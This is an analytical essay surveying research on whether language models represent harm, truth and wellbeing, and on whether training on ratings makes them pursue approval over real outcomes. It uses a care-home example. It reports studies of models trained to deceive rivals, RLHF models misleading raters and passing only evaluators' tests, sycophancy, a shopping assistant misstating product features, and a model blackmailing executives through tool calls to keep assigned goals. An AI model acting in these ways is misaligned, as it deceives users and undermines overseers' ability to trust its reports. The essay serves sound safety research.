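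Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83 to 93 per cent of the time. This is possible because the score reflects both topic and action. Suppose a request to write malware scores 9 and a request to analyse it scores 8, while a request to write an abusive message scores 5 and a request to moderate one scores 4. Each harmful request scores higher than its partner, but any threshold low enough to block the abusive message also blocks the malware analysis. Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs themselves recovered the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in all three models tested, so the activations contained it.

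The results are less reassuring outside English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced unrelated harmless prompts with ones that resembled the harmful prompts. This lowered the average AUROC on a Qwen 2.5 model by 0.003 in English and by 0.276 in languages with little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues instead that models represent harm in these languages but fail to act on it. High scores against unrelated harmless prompts can't settle the disagreement, because a shortcut based on wording would also produce them.

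### Harm and refusal

In a chat model, a direction that separates bomb-making requests from cake-making requests might encode that a request is harmful or only that the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by examining harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's representations of accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests, but at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, they resembled those of other accepted requests. The model seemed to encode harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later.

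Zhao and colleagues then steered the models by adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while a model ran. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals could not show that the two directions differed. The team therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No", so that recognising harm required a word of agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request, such as baking a cake, from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore pushes the model towards words of refusal even when those words deny that there is any harm.

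This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model judges requests, whichever word expresses the judgement, but weaker evidence that the model has a single concept of harm. The team's online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that harmfulness directions may differ across risk categories, while refusal directions vary less. A model may therefore represent the harmfulness of fraud slightly differently from that of violence.

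Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar split between refusal and moral judgement in OLMo 3. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25 per cent to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgements. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgement drew on much more of the moral content the model represented. In Llama 3.1, however, refusal also appeared to depend on that broader content.

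*The Pain Axis* (2026) compared a direction related to pain in language models and in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. In language models, scenarios in which someone harmed the model scored 1.03 higher on this direction than scenarios in which a user was suffering. In four sets of embeddings, the difference was between −0.44 and 0.30, because both kinds of scenario use words like "grief" and "abuse". Praise and compassion for the model scored close to zero, so the direction was not just responding to the model being addressed as "you". The direction represents who is being harmed, which can't be determined from the words alone. It would still be the wrong representation for the care-home system to act on, because a user's suffering does not raise it.

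### Correct definitions and shifting ratings

A model might represent harm well and still misapply the word. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

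Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, and argue that nobody who could give such a definition would make such mistakes. That seems too strong, because students often recite definitions they can't apply. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and none of the concepts was moral. But the result shows that a model can get one part of a concept's internal role right, such as its definition, and still get another part wrong. A fluent definition of "wellbeing" from the care-home system would therefore be poor evidence of how it will classify the next resident.

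Odd cases can reveal differences between models' concepts and people's that ordinary cases don't. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, asked models questions such as whether an olive is a vehicle. Text rarely discusses such questions, so a model has to rely on its concept instead of repeating a familiar answer. Some models counted words as vehicles or clothing, and some counted objects as weapons that people don't.

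Models' moral ratings also shift with the user's job, which should matter little. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each one, the user talked about their work, for example as a judge or a debt collector, without expressing any moral opinion, then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for depriving someone of pleasure varied by 36.8 points between jobs, and its rating for breaking the law by 36.2. For some jobs, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing. Gemini's rating for killing hardly moved from its average of 99.5, though a rating so near the top of the scale has little room to move.

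If the ratings reflected a fixed view of how wrong an act is, the user's job should not affect them. The results fit better with one version of the report reading, on which "wrong" is about what this user would call wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave cheating its highest rating when the user was a casino pit boss. But "breaking the law" covers acts from sit-ins to robbery, and a user's job may suggest which kind the user means. Fourie and colleagues also measured only the models' written answers, and the refusal experiments show that an answer can change while the representation of harm behind it stays the same.

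### Steering emotion concepts

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed study of a family of value-related concepts in a commercial model. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one direction per emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm".

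To check that these emotion directions responded to more than vocabulary, the team changed only the number in sentences like "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain." The activations along the directions changed with the dose. Only what the number implies about the person who took the pills can make the sentence frightening, so the directions must respond to the situation the sentence describes. Few other tests change the stakes while keeping the wording so nearly constant.

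The team also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. Claude chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered with an emotion direction while the model processed half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the "blissful" change and 15 per cent after the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the more closely an emotion's direction had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more it shifted them (a correlation of 0.85). The same representations also affected how often the model flattered users or cheated on tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues stress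 that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

Steering can change a model's choice indirectly, because the model reads what it wrote while being steered. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) ruled this out by keeping the text identical in every condition, so that only the model's stored computations differed. The models read passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model processed the passages about one zone, Berg and Kaiser added a direction associated with good or bad states. They then switched it off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the zone with the more positive steering became reliably more attractive. The models' predictions of what a stranger would choose also shifted, which suggests that they treated the goodness as a property of the zone.

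Yet nothing about the zone was good. The experiment produced the internal role of "good", including its influence on choice, without any corresponding fact. In two-factor terms, interventions like these concern the internal role. The external factor depends on what normally puts the model into that state, which steering bypasses.

### Truth, fiction and flattery

A representation of truth would help answer almost any question about outcomes. If the care-home system represented "the resident in room 12 is comfortable" as false, nobody would need a separate probe for pain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

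The statements counted as true may not have truth about the world in common. The statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor counted as true, although Mordor is fictional. "I told the jury the correct information" counted as an ethical truth because people generally approve of such behaviour, whether or not it happened. A direction that covers these cases along with the boiling point of water might encode something like "correct by the relevant standard". Representing that is reasonable, and people also call statements about Frodo true. But where the relevant standard is a set of care notes, the direction might mark a statement as correct because it matches the notes, even if the notes are wrong.

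The probes almost completely failed in two other settings, with an AUROC of around 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them, so a more general direction existed that the earlier probes had missed. But this direction may have little influence on the model's answers. Steering along it made them slightly worse, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

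Training after pretraining appears to have widened the gap. Probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the cases of flattery in the 70B model after pretraining alone, and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer of the model it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. Probes in layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly every negated statement, while those from the middle layers on classified them correctly. A probe that detects only whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make the same mistake as the early-layer probes, because it would label "Paris is not in France" as true.

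### The diamond and its measurements

None of these experiments includes a falsified record. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) does, in a small working version of the diamond-in-the-vault scenario from the work on eliciting latent knowledge. Each example is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a diamond, after which a "protector" and a "robber" run commands that can change the vault. Three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of the same hardness remains and other commands have made the vault report the right shine and description.

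The model trained on two sets of programs. The trusted set had 5,000 programs with no tampering, so the measurements always matched the outcome. The untrusted set had 20,000. In 40 per cent of these, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was present. In another 10 per cent, all three were positive but the diamond was missing. When all three measurements were positive, they were therefore wrong one time in five. The task was to separate these two groups without being told whether the diamond was present in any of the untrusted programs. In the care home, this would mean having reliable labels only for residents whose notes are obviously accurate.

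A small code model learned to predict the measurements well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for single measurements and 0.93 for whether all three were positive. Roger and colleagues then tried several ways to use the model to infer whether the diamond was really there. One was to train a probe to recognise programs with contradictory measurements, which tampering often produces, and then apply it to programs whose measurements agreed. Another was to erase the direction that encoded "all measurements positive" and train a probe on what remained. Four methods beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted set alone. The paper is inconsistent about whether any method came close to the ceiling, which was set by a probe with access to the true labels. According to the discussion of results, none did, but according to the summary table, four did.

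The methods did worse on other datasets. On stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, the ceiling was almost perfect and no method came near it. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored below chance, ranking successful deceptions above real successes. On a set of programs that might pass their tests without being correct, no method closed much of the gap.

Alex Mallen and colleagues studied a simpler case, training what they called quirky language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then fitted probes on prompts containing Alice and tested them on prompts containing Bob. In the middle layers, the probes usually still indicated the correct answer, even though the model gave the wrong one.

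On Alice's questions, however, the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could be reading either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and shows what it can do. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the required answer. With rivals the two are always opposites, so for any such probe

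AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma 2 model on the game until it lied to rivals in every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true value. Someone monitoring the model with this probe might conclude that it had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. In the deceptive models whose layers Jayabahu plotted, even the probe fitted only on allies scored 1.000 at some earlier layer and failed only at later ones. This agrees with Mallen's result and the result on negation, and suggests that models often compute what is true before they compute what to say.

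Most of the progress since 2023 has been in learning how these measurements fail. Fitting a probe on both kinds of conversation requires knowing the true value in cases where the model lies. In the care home, those cases would be the residents whose files are wrong. Jayabahu's prompts also explicitly include the value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. When the model had to infer the value instead, none of the versions tested reliably deceived rivals.

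How strongly these results bear on reference depends on what each experiment counts as the outcome. In the vault, the program's text determines whether the diamond is there, and anyone can run the program to check. In the stories about auditors, the "true" outcome was GPT-4's answer to a question about the story, which is itself a kind of report. XSTest labels a prompt unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it. A probe that matched such labels perfectly would be equally consistent with a concept of harm and a concept of what careful people judge harmful. Accuracy across many wordings is evidence against narrow versions of the report reading, on which "harm" is about certain words or a certain style of entry, but not against versions on which it is about people's considered judgements.

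Care notes also differ from the vault program because they don't determine the outcome. If two residents have identical files but only one is in pain, the model's activations will be the same for both, so no probe can tell them apart. A doctor who had only the files couldn't tell them apart either, but we wouldn't conclude that the doctor's concept of pain is about files.

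## What do models pursue when ratings and reports diverge from outcomes?

Suppose again that a carer's note reads "comfortable", the medication chart suggests pain, and the inspector ignores charts. The system writes "She is well" and doesn't change the care plan. Its concept of "well" may be about reports, in which case the answer is true as the system means it. Or the concept may be about wellbeing while the system acts to get the inspector's approval. Or the system may have missed what the chart implies. All three explanations fit the written answer, but they predict different answers to further questions.

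| Explanation | Its answer to "Is she in pain?" when no rating depends on it | After someone points out what the chart implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Well" is about reports | No | Still no, unless the entry is likely to change |
| "Well" is about wellbeing, but the system pursues approval | Yes | No change, because it had already taken the chart into account |
| The system missed the signs of pain | No | Yes, and it changes the care plan |

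The middle column is hard to observe because a system trained on ratings may answer every question as if someone will rate the answer.

### Convincing wrong answers

Developers usually train models on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. On the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a second model that imitated human raters provided the reward. On the programming problems, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

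The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
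|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the trained models invented more plausible statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

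It is less clear that the models knew their answers were wrong. A small model that can't work out the right answer may still learn which arguments persuade people, without noticing its error. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their models. Either the models didn't represent their errors or the probe measured the wrong thing, since it was derived from the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" One could show a trained model its own argument, attribute it to somebody else and ask for the flaws. If the model found them, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its error.

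### Flattery

A commercial model went wrong in a similar way in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off.

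A few weeks of extra training on ratings seems unlikely to have changed what the model's words referred to, so approval-seeking is the more natural explanation. But the episode alone doesn't rule out that the model had become worse at recognising bad ideas.

Later experiments measured how common flattery is and how people respond to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

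The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight turns, those who used the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. If developers trained a model on those ratings, they would reward it for making people less willing to repair their relationships.

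People also choose flattery after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

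Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less reason for concern. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82.3 per cent expected it to push people further apart.

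A version that flattered even more reduced this benefit, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The other studies compared flattery with neutral or critical answers, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, so the findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may like a moderate amount best. If so, training on ratings would not make models endlessly more flattering, but the amount users like could still be more than is good for them. The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about a quarrel, not whether they later apologised, and relied on other Reddit users' verdicts to decide who was in the wrong.

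Those users judged the same posts the models read, so the models didn't lack evidence, though they may have weighed it badly. Researchers could test this by retelling each story from the other person's point of view. If a model then condemned the same conduct, that would show it could recognise the wrong. But it wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing approval or had a concept of "wrong" that was about what the asker would accept, since either would make its verdict change with the asker. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether a representation of wrongdoing inside the model stayed the same while the verdict changed. The finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal suggests that it might.

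### Feedback after the outcome is known

Ignorance is easier to rule out when the relevant fact is in the prompt. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. For the cheapest product, they set this feature as present, absent or unspecified, and recorded how often the assistant claimed it was present.

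| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed present before RLHF | Claimed present after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when it didn't. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the customer could learn very little from its claims.

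The team also estimated what the assistant believed, from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the product. They measured indifference to truth as

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability the assistant gave to a statement and whether it asserted the statement. The index is 0 if its claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores 0, because lying depends on what one believes. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had not become confused about the truth so much as stopped being committed to reporting it.

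This is good evidence that the assistant was seeking approval rather than failing to notice, at least about product features. It is weaker evidence about value concepts, because the assistant could correctly represent that a television lacks 8K resolution while its concept of "a good choice for this customer" was about whether the customer would be pleased. A useful further test would have the assistant buy a television for an absent customer who will never rate the choice. If it chose one with 8K resolution, that would show it had some grasp of the customer's interests, even though its sales talk didn't serve them.

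In a companion paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the incentive to mislead by asking for feedback only after the customer had seen what the purchase was like. They defined the customer's utility U as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise

U = lowest price of any product with the feature / price paid.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and U is 0. If it says that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it and expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores one point higher than honesty if the customer gives feedback straight after the conversation, but one point lower if they give it after delivery.

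The researchers used a larger language model to play the customers and to simulate what happened after each purchase. The simulation could be imperfect as long as the assistant couldn't change the simulated outcome by describing the product differently. They then tested two trained assistants with 200 real people in an online shopping experiment.

| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
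|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants came from the same original model and saw the same information, so the difference between them was not due to what they could have known. But the honest assistant may also have been pursuing approval, and learned only that approval now came later. If so, it might not be honest when a customer will never discover the outcome, as with people in the human experiment who bought nothing and learned nothing more about the products. One could test this by checking whether the assistant is honest about a fault that will appear only years later.

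A little evidence suggests that the assistant's honesty extended beyond such incentives. After training only on shopping conversations, its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts that involved no purchases. The version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43. But the gain is small, and the model may have learned a general habit of saying that something is unspecified.

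The care home could ask for ratings after a doctor has examined the resident instead of straight after the system's report. That would help with pain the doctor can detect. It would help less with the resident whose supposed son rings every Sunday, because she would be just as pleased a month later if she still believed the caller was her son.

### Harm in words and harm through tools

The models discussed so far only produced text. When a model can also send emails or change records, its actions give further evidence of what it pursues. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts in which it can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive.

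They first had the model compare the harms with one another, and separately compare the goals. A single scale of severity agreed with 98 per cent of its judgements about pairs of harms. They then described its preference for the harmful option as

D ≈ α + β₁ × importance of the goal − β₂ × severity of the harm,

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. This simple formula explained about 56 per cent of the variation among conflicts they had left out when fitting it. The model was therefore sensitive to how bad a harm was, but a sufficiently important goal could outweigh it.

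Jaipersaud and Creager next put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond. In the first two settings below, the model got all the facts in one prompt, and in the other three it worked in a simulated mailbox.

| Setting | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| The model describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| The model issues its next action as a tool call | 73.8% |
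| Mailbox: the prompt states that only the harmful action preserves the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox: the model has to infer this from open messages | 25.4% |
| Mailbox: the model also has to find and open the messages | 2.8% |

A low rate of harmful actions can mean that the model refuses or that it never reaches a decision. The researchers therefore split the rate into two factors:

harmful actions = share of responses that resolve the conflict × harmful share of those.

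The model resolved the conflict slightly less often through tool calls than in sentences (0.869 versus 0.917), but when it did, it was much more likely to resolve it harmfully (0.849 versus 0.521). Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate of harmful resolution of 0.738 for tool calls and 0.478 for sentences.

The facts were the same in both settings, so missing information can't explain the difference. Since raters have mostly judged text, the model may have learned to avoid harmful sentences rather than harm. That would fit a version of the report reading, on which "harmful" describes how an answer looks. It would also fit a model that represents harm correctly but has learned that raters disapprove of objectionable sentences. Alternatively, putting an action into words may make its consequences easier to notice.

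Asking the model to state who will be hurt before it calls the tool would help to separate these explanations. If it described the harm accurately and still called the tool, failure to notice the harm would not explain the action. If the statement led it to choose a harmless action, failure to notice would become more likely, though the model might also be staying consistent with the acceptable sentence it had just written. Jaipersaud and Creager found that such consistency is strong. When the model first picked an option with a single letter and then acted, it took the harmful action 98 per cent of the time after picking the harmful option and 3 per cent of the time after picking refusal.

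The low rate of harmful actions in the mailbox results is only weak evidence that the model avoids harm. In the hardest setting, 84 per cent of runs ended without the model either taking the harmful action or refusing it, and about one in six of the remaining runs was harmful. The model had to infer that the harmful action would save its goal, so in many runs it may have failed to notice the opportunity rather than chosen to avoid harm. A more capable model would find the messages more often, and its rate of harmful actions could rise even if it were no more inclined to cause harm. These results come from a single model, and newer ones may behave differently.

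The experiment also doesn't clearly show that models pursue approval, because the prompt assigned the goal and the model may have been following instructions. For example, a care-home system told to protect the home's inspection rating could delete a daughter's letter of complaint because of that instruction, even if it had no tendency to please the inspector. Researchers could vary the instruction and the rater's preferences separately to see which one the model's behaviour follows.

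### Barnett's argument

These results bear on a dispute about whether language models have already solved part of the alignment problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, recalled that Yudkowsky and others had long stressed how hard it would be to write down what people value. A designer who leaves out one important consideration might get a machine that achieves its stated goal but sacrifices everything else. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge the outcomes people described to it about as well as most people can. For example, it would not recommend that a care home sedate its residents to reduce complaints. Barnett argued that because anyone can ask GPT-4 for such judgements, it amounts to a usable, if imperfect, specification of human values, and that this part of the problem has turned out easier than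 expected.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people value. The hard part, they said, was making its behaviour serve those values, and a model can predict a person's moral judgement without acting on it. Barnett answered that his claim went beyond understanding, because people can query the model and use its judgements, for example as a reward for training another system, which they couldn't do with knowledge hidden inside an AI. He accepted that getting an AI to pursue the specified values was a separate problem.

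The experiments support Yudkowsky's distinction. The shopping assistant's beliefs still contained information about the products while it misled customers, and Qwen ranked harms consistently but chose harmful tool calls in most of its scenarios. Neither result refutes Barnett, because a model's judgements could be a good specification even if the model didn't act on them.

A more serious difficulty for Barnett is that the model judges descriptions. If a model with faultless moral judgement saw only the carers' notes, and the notes described two residents as "comfortable", it would rate them equally even if one was in pain. Using its judgements as a reward would favour good notes, just as an inspector's labels do when she copies the entries. GPT-4 maps descriptions to judgements, so somebody still has to ensure that the descriptions are true.

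The models' judgements also depend on who asks. The forum posts raise the kind of everyday moral question that a specification should handle well, but 11 models sided with the poster in about half the cases where other readers did not. A developer could probably get better judgements by asking about a stranger's conduct, which would make Barnett's specification more useful. But the developer would need to know which way of asking gives the right answer, and could not learn this from the model alone.

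### Do a trained character's values extend to far more capable systems?

One way to close the gap between judging well and acting well would be to train the model to act as a character with good values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, think something like this already happens. They propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the system behaves.

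The proposal explains why a model trained to write insecure code that users had not requested also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly adds vulnerabilities to code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Training on prompts that requested insecure code did not have this effect, because complying with a request is not a sign of malice.

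The same reasoning applies to ratings. A character who tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks is more likely to be a smooth salesman than an honest adviser who made a mistake. If raters reward such answers, training should select the salesman, who may be just as misleading about a resident's health. This is consistent with the small changes in the shopping assistants' honesty on unrelated tests.

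But approval-seeking might not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, the router might learn to pick a sympathetic listener for one user and a provocative debater for another. The system as a whole would then aim to keep users talking even though neither character did, and researchers who studied only the characters' values would miss that aim.

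Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant explains a model's behaviour. In one of their tests, a user wrote that a coin toss would decide whether they asked for help with a dice problem or with poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across variants of the test, the version before post-training usually gave the two results roughly equal chances. So the Assistant's preferences, or something like them, affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

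*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona model for the sake of argument but denies that it will keep superintelligent AI safe. The training text contains no real examples of a superintelligence, so a far more capable model would have to extrapolate how its character would think about questions no human has considered. People extend their values through a particular kind of learning and reflection that starts from rewards such as pleasure and pain. A model would extend its character's values while developers rewarded it for solving math and programming problems. The author sees no reason why these processes should produce the same values, and doubts that goodness is a natural abstraction simple enough to make them converge.

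Human authors wrote the dialogue of fiction's benevolent superintelligences, such as the Minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels. A model that imitates these characters has therefore learned how people imagine such a being rather than how one would reason.

In replies to the post, one reader objected that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent examples to follow either. If the post's argument works, it may count against nearly every way of making a mind smarter. Another reader saw no reason to expect a sudden change in motives, because developers alternate between training for character and training for ability, so the motives they have reinforced should mostly persist. On this view, the danger is a character that was only signalling virtue and stops once it has enough power. Another reply was that developers need only produce trustworthy AI researchers of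 about human ability, who could then work on aligning their successors.

The prediction of continuity has some support at current scales. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their model becoming less useful during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They still expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character. Their observation is informal and comes from systems whose answers people can mostly check.

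If the character's concept of wellbeing refers to wellbeing itself, a more capable version could discover that the character had been wrong about what makes lives go well, whereas if it refers to what human raters approve of, greater ability would only help the system predict their approval. But even a system whose concept refers to wellbeing needs evidence to correct its mistakes, and a reward for solving mathematical problems doesn't provide that evidence. Developers could look for early signs of trouble by giving successive versions of a model unfamiliar cases, such as the implant that leaves pain intact but stops a resident from minding it, and checking whether the model's judgements and actions drift as it receives more training on mathematics and code.
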